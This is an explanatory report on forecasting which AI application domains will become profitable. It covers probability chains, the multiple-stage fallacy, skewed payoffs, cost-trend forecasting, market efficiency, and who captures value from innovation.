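# Predicting which AI domains will become highly profitable, and how high stakes drive speculative investment

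## What it means to call an AI domain profitable in advance

A narrow AI domain, or domain for short, is a class of task to which people apply artificial intelligence (AI), such as translating documents, driving cars or writing software. Companies can spend years building a system for a domain before the first customer pays, so they and their backers have to guess early which domains will repay the money. Speculative investment is money they commit before there is evidence that a domain can repay it, in the hope of a large payoff. The prize, or the stakes, is the profit available to whoever succeeds. Economists of innovation and historians of investment booms have long studied such guesses, and research on forecasting provides ways to state them precisely enough to check.

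### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a domain "profitable" may mean that the technology will work, that customers will pay for it, that the suppliers as a group will profit, or that a particular investor will profit. Each of these can be true while the next is false.

Suppose ten firms each spend $50 million building software that checks freight invoices for errors, and the best systems catch as many errors as an experienced clerk. The technology works, but if every shipper's accounting package already includes a check that is nearly as good at no extra charge, hardly anyone will pay for the new software and the firms will lose their combined $500 million.

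Now suppose that shippers do pay, and that over the product's life they pay $300 million more than the service costs to run. The ten firms spent $500 million, so together they still lose $200 million despite having satisfied customers. If the surplus were $800 million instead, they would come out $300 million ahead. This report calls a domain profitable only in the second case, when its suppliers together earn more than they spent, including the cost of failed attempts. Even then, one firm may take $750 million of the $800 million, in which case most backers of the other nine lose money. A backer of the winner can also lose money, since an investor who paid $90 million for a tenth of that firm would get only $75 million back.

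A domain's profit has to include the losses from failed attempts. Anyone who looks only at the surviving firm sees $700 million of profit on $50 million of spending and badly misjudges the domain. An investor's gain is also poor evidence about the domain, because someone who sells at the height of the excitement can get rich from shares in suppliers that never cover their costs, leaving a later buyer with the loss.

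### Multiplying the steps

To forecast whether suppliers as a group will profit, it helps to split the claim into steps and give each a probability:

P(profit) = P(capability by the date) × P(adoption | capability) × P(capture | capability and adoption)

The vertical bar reads "given". Capability means that systems do the task well enough and cheaply enough for the intended use. Adoption means that customers pay for them at scale. Capture means that suppliers keep enough of the benefit, instead of passing it to customers or rivals, to cover everything they spent. With invented numbers:

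0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168

A probability of 0.168 is about one chance in six, although none of the three probabilities behind it seems very low alone. Out of 1,000 such domains, the technology would work in 700, customers would pay in 420 of those, and suppliers would profit in 168 of those. Of the 832 failures, 300 would be technical and 532 would come after the technology had worked. An impressive demonstration should therefore raise a forecast less than it may seem to warrant. Even if it settled the technical question completely, the forecast would rise only from 0.168 to 0.24.

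We can judge any piece of news the same way, by how far it would move the final estimate. With the invented numbers above, learning whether customers pay would shift the profit forecast by 0.19 on average, and learning whether the technology works would shift it by 0.10. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues applied this idea to the debate about risks from AI. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters, drew up 75 linked questions whose answers would change the participants' views, and estimated how much information each question carried about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

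The later probabilities must be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, which is easy to get wrong. The unconditional chance of adoption is 0.42, which already includes the risk of technical failure. The unconditional chance of capture is 0.168, which includes both the technical and adoption risks. Multiplying 0.7 × 0.42 × 0.168 gives about 0.05, less than a third of the correct answer of 0.168, because it counts the technical risk three times and the adoption risk twice.

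The statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2 per cent, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with a 50 per cent chance at each. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), a post on Tim van Gelder's blog, recounts an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. He argued that a candidate who has passed five stages is probably much stronger than anyone thought, so his chance at the sixth may be well above 50 per cent. After Trump had passed four stages, prediction markets gave him a 74 per cent chance of winning the nomination, whereas a 50 per cent chance at each of the two remaining stages would have given him 25 per cent.

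AI domains have the same structure. If driverless cars work, then the trials will have gone well, regulators will have seen the results, and firms will have learned to run fleets. A forecaster has to imagine that world before estimating adoption, and the estimate may be higher than today's doubts suggest. The estimate of how much of the value a firm can keep may be lower, if every rival can copy the method that made the cars work.

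Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. The forum entry *multiple stage fallacy* warns that listing enough stages can make almost any proposition look unlikely, including ones that turn out true. The equation is exact, but people can put the wrong numbers into it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slight pessimism at every step compounds. If the true figures were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the product would be 0.28, but a forecaster who subtracted 0.1 from each would get 0.168, which is 40 per cent too low. A stage may also be unnecessary. Cars that cannot drive everywhere might still earn money on fixed routes, so "capability" should mean the least that a paying use requires.

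Van Gelder's post also discusses the opposite error, in which people allegedly don't multiply the probabilities in the chain at all. This error seems more dangerous in a sales pitch, where three plausible claims in a row make the listener feel that the conclusion is plausible too.

### Why a probable loss can attract money

A probability of 0.168 is not enough to decide whether to invest, because the decision also depends on the size of the payoff. For example, suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of paying $30 million and a 95% chance of paying nothing. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.05 × $30 million = $1.5 million. A buyer will probably lose the $1 million, but the average result after paying for the ticket is a gain of $0.5 million.

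Spread is how widely the outcomes scatter. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which for the ticket is about $6.5 million, thirteen times the expected gain. Skew is how lopsided the outcomes are. A coin toss that wins $7 million on heads and loses $6 million on tails has the same expected gain as the ticket, $0.5 million, and about the same standard deviation, but no skew. The ticket holder loses a limited sum 19 times in 20 and otherwise wins a large one, while the person tossing the coin loses $6 million half the time.

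Forecasters often describe the spread of possible outcomes as a range between two percentiles, which can mislead when a bet is lopsided. The ticket's 10th and 90th percentile results are both a loss of $1 million, so the range between them has no width and leaves out the only outcome that makes the ticket worth buying.

Investing in many firms helps less than one might hope. If each of 20 firms has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that none succeeds is still 36 per cent. Firms within one AI domain are also not independent, because they all fail if the technology never works.

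### What a forecast has to fix

A forecast also needs wording that lets somebody check it. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, the documentation of a commercial forecasting tool, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless taxi company. The question has no answer until someone defines "expand", which could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart. *'Operationalizable' questions*, a set of guidelines for question writers, recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and give the question a definite answer.

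The forecast "AI translation will be profitable" is too vague to check. To make it checkable, the forecaster would have to specify what counts as AI translation, how profitability is measured, what level counts as profitable, and by what date.

An AI domain's boundary is harder to draw than that of most products. It is unclear, for example, whether translation includes the free feature on a phone or an agency whose staff correct machine drafts. A general model that translates, writes code and answers questions also has a single training bill, and there is no obvious right way to assign a share of it to translation. The same domain can show a profit or a loss depending on how that bill is split.

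Revenue is the easiest measure to find but the least informative about profit. Companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and it can rise quickly while losses grow. Cumulative profit since the first spending comes closest to the definition above. A threshold of zero is possible but low, because money invested at 7 per cent a year nearly doubles in ten years, and a domain that only breaks even after a decade has done worse than that. The forecast also needs a date, because without one it can never be proven wrong.

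AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. This wording is a good model because it specifies a place, a threshold and a year. A similar question for AI might be whether all companies that have ever sold driverless taxi rides in the United States, including those that have closed, will have made a combined cumulative operating profit by 31 December 2032.

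Even a question like that can go wrong. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the common failures. If an owner moved development costs into another division's accounts, that would be an example of both. Some true insights are also hard to word precisely. A person who said in 1970 that the great advances would come in computers, not rockets, was right, but even now it is hard to write a test that the claim would have passed.

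The tournament used the Brier score, which in its original form adds up the squared errors on "yes" and "no"; lower is better. A forecast of 0.168 scores 0.06 if the domain fails and 1.38 if it succeeds, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5 either way. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 17 per cent chance happens about one time in six. It takes roughly 90 independent questions to separate, by two standard errors, a forecaster whose events have a true 70 per cent chance of happening from one whose events have a 60 per cent chance. Few AI domains have run long enough for their profitability to be settled, so nobody has a long track record of predicting it.

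### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of heavy traffic can make itself wrong by sending drivers down another road. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that such effects undermine economic forecasting in general.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple models of how a forecast can change an event's chance of happening. Let p be the chance without a forecast and q the chance the forecaster publishes. In the first model, the true chance moves towards the forecast and becomes αq + (1 − α)p, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people respond. If p is 0.168 and α is 0.5, publishing a hyped forecast of 0.6 raises the true chance to 0.384, so the forecast partly fulfils itself but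 is still too high. In the second model, a confident forecast pulls the true chance back towards 0.5, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. The true chance becomes 0.5s + (1 − s)p, where s = 4(q − 0.5)² is the strength of the pull. With the same p, a forecaster who honestly publishes 0.168 makes the true chance 0.31, while publishing 0.25 makes it 0.25, so that forecast is accurate.

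Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast can exist. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows more hopefully that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the forecasts affect outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 20 per cent chance happen 20 per cent of the time. But his method learns from repeated draws of the same process, and each AI domain develops only once. Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a forecaster who gave every domain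 a 17 per cent chance of success would be perfectly calibrated if 17 per cent of them succeeded, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose between domains.

A profit forecast can raise some of the odds that profit depends on and lower others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a domain has a 0.7 chance of capability, 0.6 of adoption and 0.4 of capture, which multiply to 0.168. A respected forecast of large profits then attracts heavy investment. The money funds research that raises the chance of capability to 0.85 and marketing that raises adoption to 0.65. But it also funds many competitors, who cut prices and lower the chance of capture to 0.25. The product falls to 0.138, even though the technology is more likely to work and customers are more likely to pay. If the suppliers then lose money, an observer cannot easily tell whether the forecast was wrong from the start or became wrong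 because investors believed it.

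## What can be known before the profits appear

Before a domain makes a profit, a forecaster can find out how much people already spend on the task, how fast the technology is getting cheaper, and whether anyone has started to pay for it. Spending and early customers mostly help predict adoption, while cost trends mostly help predict capability. None of this helps much in predicting capture, the share of the value that sellers keep, so a forecaster can get all of it right and still be wrong about profit.

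### Existing spending

If companies pay clerks $10 billion a year to check invoices, a machine that checks invoices has an obvious market, but $10 billion is a poor estimate of what its suppliers will collect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine can take over 30 per cent of the work at a fifth of the clerks' price. Its suppliers then receive 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = $0.6 billion a year, before any costs. The lower price might lead companies to buy five times as much checking from the machine, which would raise revenue to $3 billion. The clerks' wages are the same in both cases, so the forecast depends on how demand responds to price, which nobody has observed yet.

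Spending figures also don't help with tasks that nobody pays for yet. A forecaster in 2003 who looked up spending on social networking would have found almost nothing.

### Trends in cost

Cost forecasts have the best published record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, using only the data up to that year, they calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years and extended it by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

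In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost falls at a steady average rate, but every year adds a random shock whose effect never wears off. The typical error in the logarithm after τ years is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the usual size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ comes from the shocks piling up, and the τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend in the first place. For solar panels K is about 0.15. With m = 5, the typical error after ten years is 0.82, which means the forecast is wrong by a factor of about 2.3. With 33 past changes, the factor falls to about 1.7.

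The real squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. When Farmer and Lafond added a term for this carry-over, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. The match is less impressive because they chose the size of the term to produce it, although a single value had to fit all 20 horizons.

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year. The fuller model puts the middle forecast for 2030 at about 15 cents, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 2 cents to $1.13. It gives about a 5 per cent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. A forecast like that is useful to someone planning a power grid, but much less useful to a manufacturer whose costs are 14 cents per watt, because the range includes prices well above and well below that.

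The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and crude oil. They also found that the technologies that improved fastest had the largest yearly shocks, which is discouraging for forecasts of a field that moves as fast as AI.

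Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, argue that the vast majority of technologies never show a lasting fall in cost. For the few that do, the researchers compared simple trend methods with the models that inform climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 per cent a year, which would leave 77 per cent of the original cost after ten years, and none reached 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year, which leaves only 20 per cent. A trend forecast that other researchers had published in 2010 came far closer than any of these projections.

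The comparison is a little unfair, since the modellers did not mean their projections as forecasts, and many had built in a minimum cost. But experts have also greatly underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Knowing a technology well seems to do little to prevent errors in predicting its costs.

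Way and colleagues used Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output to date doubles. If cost falls 20 per cent per doubling and output doubles every two years, cost falls about 10.6 per cent a year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this law and five others on 62 technologies. Wright's law predicted costs best, but a plain trend over time did nearly as well, because output usually grows at a steady rate.

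To forecast profit with Wright's law, an investor has to estimate future output, which depends on how many customers will buy and so is a large part of what the investor is trying to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the law on 51 products and found errors about the size the paper's theory predicted, but it used the true future output, which an investor wouldn't know. Way and colleagues also used the true future output in their historical tests.

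New technologies also have short records. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts predict the costs of new technologies badly but are better at judging how complex a design is and how much it needs customising for each site. Sievert and colleagues (2024) turned such judgements into cost ranges for three energy technologies, and the ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. This is encouraging, but the overlap could partly reflect how wide the ranges were.

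Even with a good cost forecast, it may be unclear when a product will become worth selling. Suppose a machine does a task for $80 that a clerk does for $10. If the machine's cost falls 30 per cent a year, it becomes cheaper than the clerk after about six years. At 20 per cent this takes more than nine years, and at 40 per cent about four. A company with enough money for seven years would survive at 30 or 40 per cent but go bankrupt at 20 per cent, even if it correctly predicted that the machine would eventually become cheaper.

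### Early customers and expert lists

People who pay for an early version provide better evidence of future profit than people who admire a demonstration, but this evidence is weaker if domains that later lose money often have such customers too. In the earlier invented example, the chance of profit was 0.168. Suppose that 80 per cent of domains that become profitable have early customers who renew at full price, and that only 30 per cent of the others do. Seeing renewals then raises the chance of profit to 0.35. If the supplier sells below cost, renewals become common in unprofitable domains too. If 60 per cent of those domains have them, seeing renewals raises the chance only to 0.21.

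Choosing domains before they have customers is even harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) reviewed 40 "breakthrough technologies" that *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005 with the help of leading experts. By about 2015, only four had annual sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million. Funk also lists eight technologies that passed $10 billion but that the magazine never picked, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion).

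Funk thinks the magazine listened too much to university scientists and so picked fields of research when it should have picked products. He contrasts its record with that of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose 1967 predictions for the year 2000 came true more than 40 per cent of the time. But a prediction can come true without creating a $10 billion market, so the two success rates are not comparable. Funk also measured sales, not profits, and ten or so years may have been too short a period to judge the choices. The magazine chose natural language processing in 2001 and "universal translation" in 2004. Funk put sales for the first at between $1 billion and $5 billion and left out the second as too vague to measure. Both choices look much better now that chatbots are widely used.

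### Why some things may be unknowable

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods. If we could work out today what we will discover in ten years, we would already have discovered it. Since knowledge strongly affects history, he concluded, nobody can predict the course of history scientifically either.

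Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but it does not rule out predicting the discovery's effects. Way and colleagues make this point about solar power, whose cost was predictable even though the particular inventions that lowered it were not. The argument is also weaker for domains that need only engineering and sales, not a new discovery. It is strongest where a domain depends on one specific breakthrough and has no earlier trend to extend.

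The economist Frank Knight made a different distinction, between risk and uncertainty, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Risk is a chance that people can measure, by calculation or from many similar cases, while uncertainty is a chance they cannot measure because the case is too unlike any other. One of his examples of risk is champagne bottles bursting. A producer who knows what share of bottles will burst adds their cost to the price of the rest. Competitors do the same, so nobody earns a special profit from bearing the risk. Knight thought true profit came from uncertainty, where someone has to act on a judgement that others cannot check.

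Farmer and Lafond pooled data on 53 technologies, which can be seen as an attempt to turn uncertainty about costs into measurable risk. Nobody has done that for the profits of AI domains, because there are too few finished cases. A forecaster can still give a probability of 17 per cent and bet on it, but can't calculate that figure from the frequency of past outcomes.

Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian at Stanford, collected cases in which people misjudged what an invention was for. Alexander Graham Bell described his telephone patent as an improvement in telegraphy. Western Union then turned down the chance to buy it for $100,000, as *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* recounts. Guglielmo Marconi expected people to use radio mainly where wires could not go, such as between ships and the shore, and did not foresee broadcasting. Lawyers at Bell Laboratories, where researchers had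 helped invent the laser, hesitated to patent it because they thought it was irrelevant to telephones. The first transatlantic cable to use lasers and glass fibre, in 1988, could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable in 1966.

Bell Laboratories belonged to a telephone company, so its lawyers would have known how much people spent on calls. But nobody could yet make glass fibre clear enough to carry them. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* reports Rosenberg's two general explanations, that new technologies usually arrive in a primitive state and that their success may depend on other inventions that do not exist yet.

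Rosenberg told a conference in 1994 that the future had been "obviously not obvious" to people at the time, according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. His cases make that plausible, but he chose them because they were surprising, so they don't show how often people predict an invention's use correctly. People rarely retell stories of inventions that were used as expected. The laser also suggests that cost trends are safer to forecast than the uses of an invention. Someone who had never heard of lasers but had tracked the cost of a transatlantic call might have predicted in 1966 that it would keep falling.

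### If everyone can see the profit

Economists have a more general reason to doubt that anyone can make money by foreseeing profits. Suppose everyone knows that a company's shares, which cost $60 today, will be worth $110 in a year. If investors normally want a 10 per cent return on such shares, they will buy them until the price reaches about $100. Anyone who buys after that earns the ordinary 10 per cent, however good their forecast was. The extra gain goes to whoever owned the shares before the price rose.

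Other companies can also see the same profit and put money into rival products, and this competition may eliminate the profit.

Entry by new firms can make a forecast of profit false, but a rise in the share price only changes who gains from the domain, not how profitable it is. People may therefore be able to tell which domains will be profitable even if nobody can beat the market. The price also implies a forecast. Suppose a start-up will be worth $1 billion if its domain becomes profitable and nothing otherwise. If investors value it at $170 million, they are behaving as if the chance is about 17 per cent (ignoring interest and any extra return for risk). Someone who believes the chance is 30 per cent should check whether they know something the sellers don't.

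*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, may offer a good answer to the argument that prices already contain all information. If they did, nobody would pay to find information they could read from the price for free, and without that research, prices could not contain it. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough for people to earn back what they spend on research.

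An investor might spend $2 million testing invoice software on real invoices before putting $50 million into the company that makes it. The test is worth doing only if it adds at least 4 per cent to the return. As more investors run such tests, prices move closer to what the companies are worth and the advantage shrinks, until the last investor to run one only just recovers its cost. Some people can therefore predict profits better than the market, but most of their extra return pays for the research. Reading about an impressive demonstration in the newspaper does not give an investor this advantage.

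The argument is weaker for private start-ups than for public companies. Pessimists usually cannot bet against a start-up and can only decline to invest, so its price may reflect the views of the most optimistic investors.

### UberTool

Sometimes the promised payoff is so large that the probability hardly seems to matter. The economist Robin Hanson described such a case in "Fund UberTool?", a November 2008 blog post that opens *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist looking at the business plan of UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to spend millions on improving them in a closed loop, while selling almost nothing. Once the tools are good enough, it expects its costs to be so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

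Hanson noted that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, then asked what would convince someone that the chance was even that large. With invented numbers, a $10 million investment with a $10 trillion payoff breaks even at odds of one in a million. The expected payoff is $100 million if the true odds are one in 100,000, but only $10,000 if they are one in a billion. An investor could not tell from a track record which odds are right, because that would take millions of similar ventures. The founders can also make any probability look good enough by claiming a larger payoff.

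An investor can look for similar cases. Hanson counted at most three times in human history when a burst of mutually improving tools had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that farming was too low a standard and that UberTool would have to be doing something on the scale of the first animal or human brains. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in such a plan would not act that way.

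The closest real attempt Hanson could find was by Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This was an unusually good forecast of what people would use computers for, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the difference was that the team's work improved the team itself much less directly than an AI would improve itself by rewriting its own code.

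One failure is not enough to decide between them. But an investor who had fully understood Engelbart's demonstration and backed his team because of it would have been right about the domains and still lost their money.

### Some domain, or this one

Predicting that at least one domain will become profitable is much easier than predicting which one. Suppose there are ten domains, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming profitable. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent, but someone who has to name the domain in advance has only a 10 per cent chance of being right.

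The outcomes of AI domains, like those of firms within one domain, are not independent, because many domains rely on the same underlying technology. Suppose the shared technology has a 50 per cent chance of becoming good enough, and each domain then has a 20 per cent chance of becoming profitable. If the technology falls short, none of them does. Each domain's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one becomes profitable drops to 45 per cent. The table shows four invented cases, including this one. In every row, each domain has a 10 per cent chance and the expected number of profitable domains is one.

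| How the ten domains are linked | At least one pays | Three or more pay |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 7% |
| Shared technology works half the time, then each has a 20% chance | 45% | 16% |
| Shared technology works one time in five, then each has a 50% chance | 20% | 19% |
| All succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between domains raises the chance that none becomes profitable. Except in the last step, it also raises the chance that several become profitable at once.

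This gives investors a reason to fund general systems, which can serve many domains, and to put off choosing among the domains. Suppose that, on average, one domain in ten becomes profitable and returns $800 million. If a separate system for each domain costs $100 million, covering ten domains costs $1 billion, for an expected loss of $200 million. If a general system costs $400 million to build and $20 million to adapt to each domain, covering all ten costs $600 million, for an expected gain of $200 million. The general system makes money if a single domain is profitable, while separate systems make money only if at least two are. The general system's owner can also try it with customers in every domain and pay for the full adaptation only where they seem interested.

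Funk's results partly fit this reasoning. The four picks that reached $10 billion, and the eight technologies the magazine missed, all depended on processors, memory, displays or internet connections that were rapidly getting better and cheaper. But so did some of the disappointments, such as wireless sensor networks, which were still below $1 billion. Better components made many products possible, but an observer couldn't tell from the components alone which products people would buy.

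The calculation also assumes that the owner of the general system receives the whole $800 million from a profitable domain. If several companies have general systems that do the job equally well, customers may keep most of it.

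## Who keeps the money when a technology works

A forecaster can be right that a technology will be useful and wrong that the company behind it will profit. The British company EMI introduced its CT scanner in the United States in 1973. The scanner turned X-rays into cross-sectional images of the body, and hospitals wanted such machines. But EMI lost its lead in the market within six years and had left the business by the eighth. In 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of scanner sales forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company, Thorn.

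### Copying and complementary assets

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, the economist David Teece explains such cases mainly by how easily rivals can copy the invention and who owns whatever else is needed to sell it.

How easily rivals can copy an invention depends on the technology and on the law. Coca-Cola has kept its formula secret, but nobody could do the same with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. Patents protect new chemicals fairly well, but rivals can design around many other patents at modest cost. Written instructions also spread to rivals more easily than skills that someone has to demonstrate in person.

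Teece calls the other things needed to sell an invention complementary assets. They include manufacturing, distribution and repair services and, for an AI product, data and computing power. Some are generic, like the factories that make running shoes, and an inventor can hire them from many owners. Others are specialised and scarce. If the invention is easy to copy and one company controls a scarce asset that every seller needs, that company could take all the profit.

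EMI's scanner was more complicated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was not set up to provide. General Electric and Technicare already provided both for other medical machines and had good reputations with hospitals. They could also study EMI's scanner and copy its main features. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. Teece thinks EMI should have found a partner such as Siemens. But weak servicing was probably not the only reason EMI failed, because in 1977 the US government began to require approval for expensive hospital equipment, which severely shrank the market.

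Complementary assets, such as factories and distribution, matter less while companies are still competing over the product's design. Once most customers settle on one design, sellers compete on price, and these assets become decisive. Early profits in a domain are therefore weak evidence about who will profit later.

### An invoice checker, step by step

Suppose a start-up sells AI software that checks freight invoices, and that the software saves each customer $100,000 a year and costs $20,000 a year per customer to run. That leaves $80,000 a year per customer for someone to keep.

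If a start-up rents a general AI model and adds some instructions, a rival can copy the product within weeks by renting the same model and writing similar instructions. Copying would take much longer if the start-up had trained its software on ten million invoices that clerks had corrected, and nobody else could get those corrections.

The next step is to list what else a sale requires. The checker needs a model, computers, salespeople and a connection to the customer's accounting software. Salespeople are easy to hire, and several companies rent out models. But if nearly all the customers use the same accounting package, its owner can charge for the connection or refuse it.

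The table shows who keeps the $80,000, assuming that a seller without competitors can charge the full $100,000 and that equally good competitors push the price down to cost.

| | Anyone can connect to the accounting package | One company controls the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Checker is hard to copy | The start-up | The start-up and the accounting company, who have to bargain |
| Checker is easy to copy | Customers | The accounting company |

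The checker is equally useful in all four cases. The accounting company might also build its own checker; Teece warns that a partner with a scarce asset can become a competitor. If several accounting companies compete, they may let checkers connect for free, in which case customers keep more of the money.

The forecast also has to state which companies count as suppliers. If the accounting company takes the whole $80,000, the domain could look unprofitable unless the forecast counts that company as a supplier along with the companies that make checkers.

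### The average share

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit of innovation in US business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity with profits and counted only profit above the normal return on investment. He concluded that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and that this extra profit then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as rivals catch up.

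A simplified version of the calculation shows how 7 per cent becomes about 2. Suppose an innovation saves society $1 a year forever. If r is the rate at which people discount future money, that stream is worth 1/r today. If the innovator keeps a share a of the first year's saving and its profit shrinks at rate d, the profit is worth a/(r + d). Dividing the second by the first gives

share kept = a × r / (r + d)

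With a = 0.07, d = 0.20 and r = 0.09, the share is 0.022. The value of r was chosen to reproduce his estimate. If rivals took much longer to catch up, so that profit shrank by only 5 per cent a year, the share would rise to 0.045. It would still be low because innovators keep so little even at the start.

The main weakness is that Nordhaus inferred this from figures for the whole economy. Productivity also rises because of improvements that no company tried to sell, and profits rise and fall for reasons unrelated to innovation. The 20 per cent is closer to a judgement than a measurement. His estimate is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which suppliers keep half of a technology's benefit. But it doesn't mean investors in innovation usually lose money, because it leaves out the normal return they earn. Because it is an average, it also doesn't show how much industries differ.

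### Airlines and operating systems

Air travel transformed the world, but airlines keep very little of what passengers pay. The International Air Transport Association forecast in June 2025 that airlines would make a profit of $36 billion that year on revenue of $979 billion. That is 3.7 per cent of revenue, or about $7 per passenger. Any airline with enough money can buy the same aircraft from Boeing or Airbus. A half-empty flight also costs almost as much to operate as a full one, so airlines cut fares to fill seats.

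Microsoft, by contrast, kept $9.4 billion of its $23.0 billion revenue as profit in the year to June 2000, or 41 per cent. A rival could write an operating system that worked just as well, but it would not run the programs that people had already bought. Developers wrote programs for the system with the most users, and those programs attracted more users.

This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets one very successful company against a whole industry, but it also shows how hard it is to apply Teece's framework in advance. In the 1980s Teece treated the IBM PC as a classic case of a follower winning, and he suggested that IBM might have overtaken Apple for good. IBM had licensed the operating system from Microsoft, and nearly all the manufacturers that later copied the PC needed it too. Teece was right that scarce complementary assets would decide who profited, but the most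 valuable one belonged to Microsoft. IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005.

### Falling prices and a short lead

AI models quickly became much cheaper to use. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using a model that matched the test score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

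A developer's profit margin can rise even as its price falls. Suppose it cuts its price from $20 to $2 while its running cost drops from $15 to $0.50. Its margin rises from 25 to 75 per cent, although it has to sell more than three times as much to earn the same total profit. The danger is that competitors cut prices faster than costs fall.

Many of those competitors use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several hosting companies can then sell access to the same model, which pushes its price towards the cost of the computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.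 Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months, so these estimates show little sign that open models are catching up.

Other measurements give different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was well ahead of both. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some companies that host open models run them badly, which would make the gap look too large.

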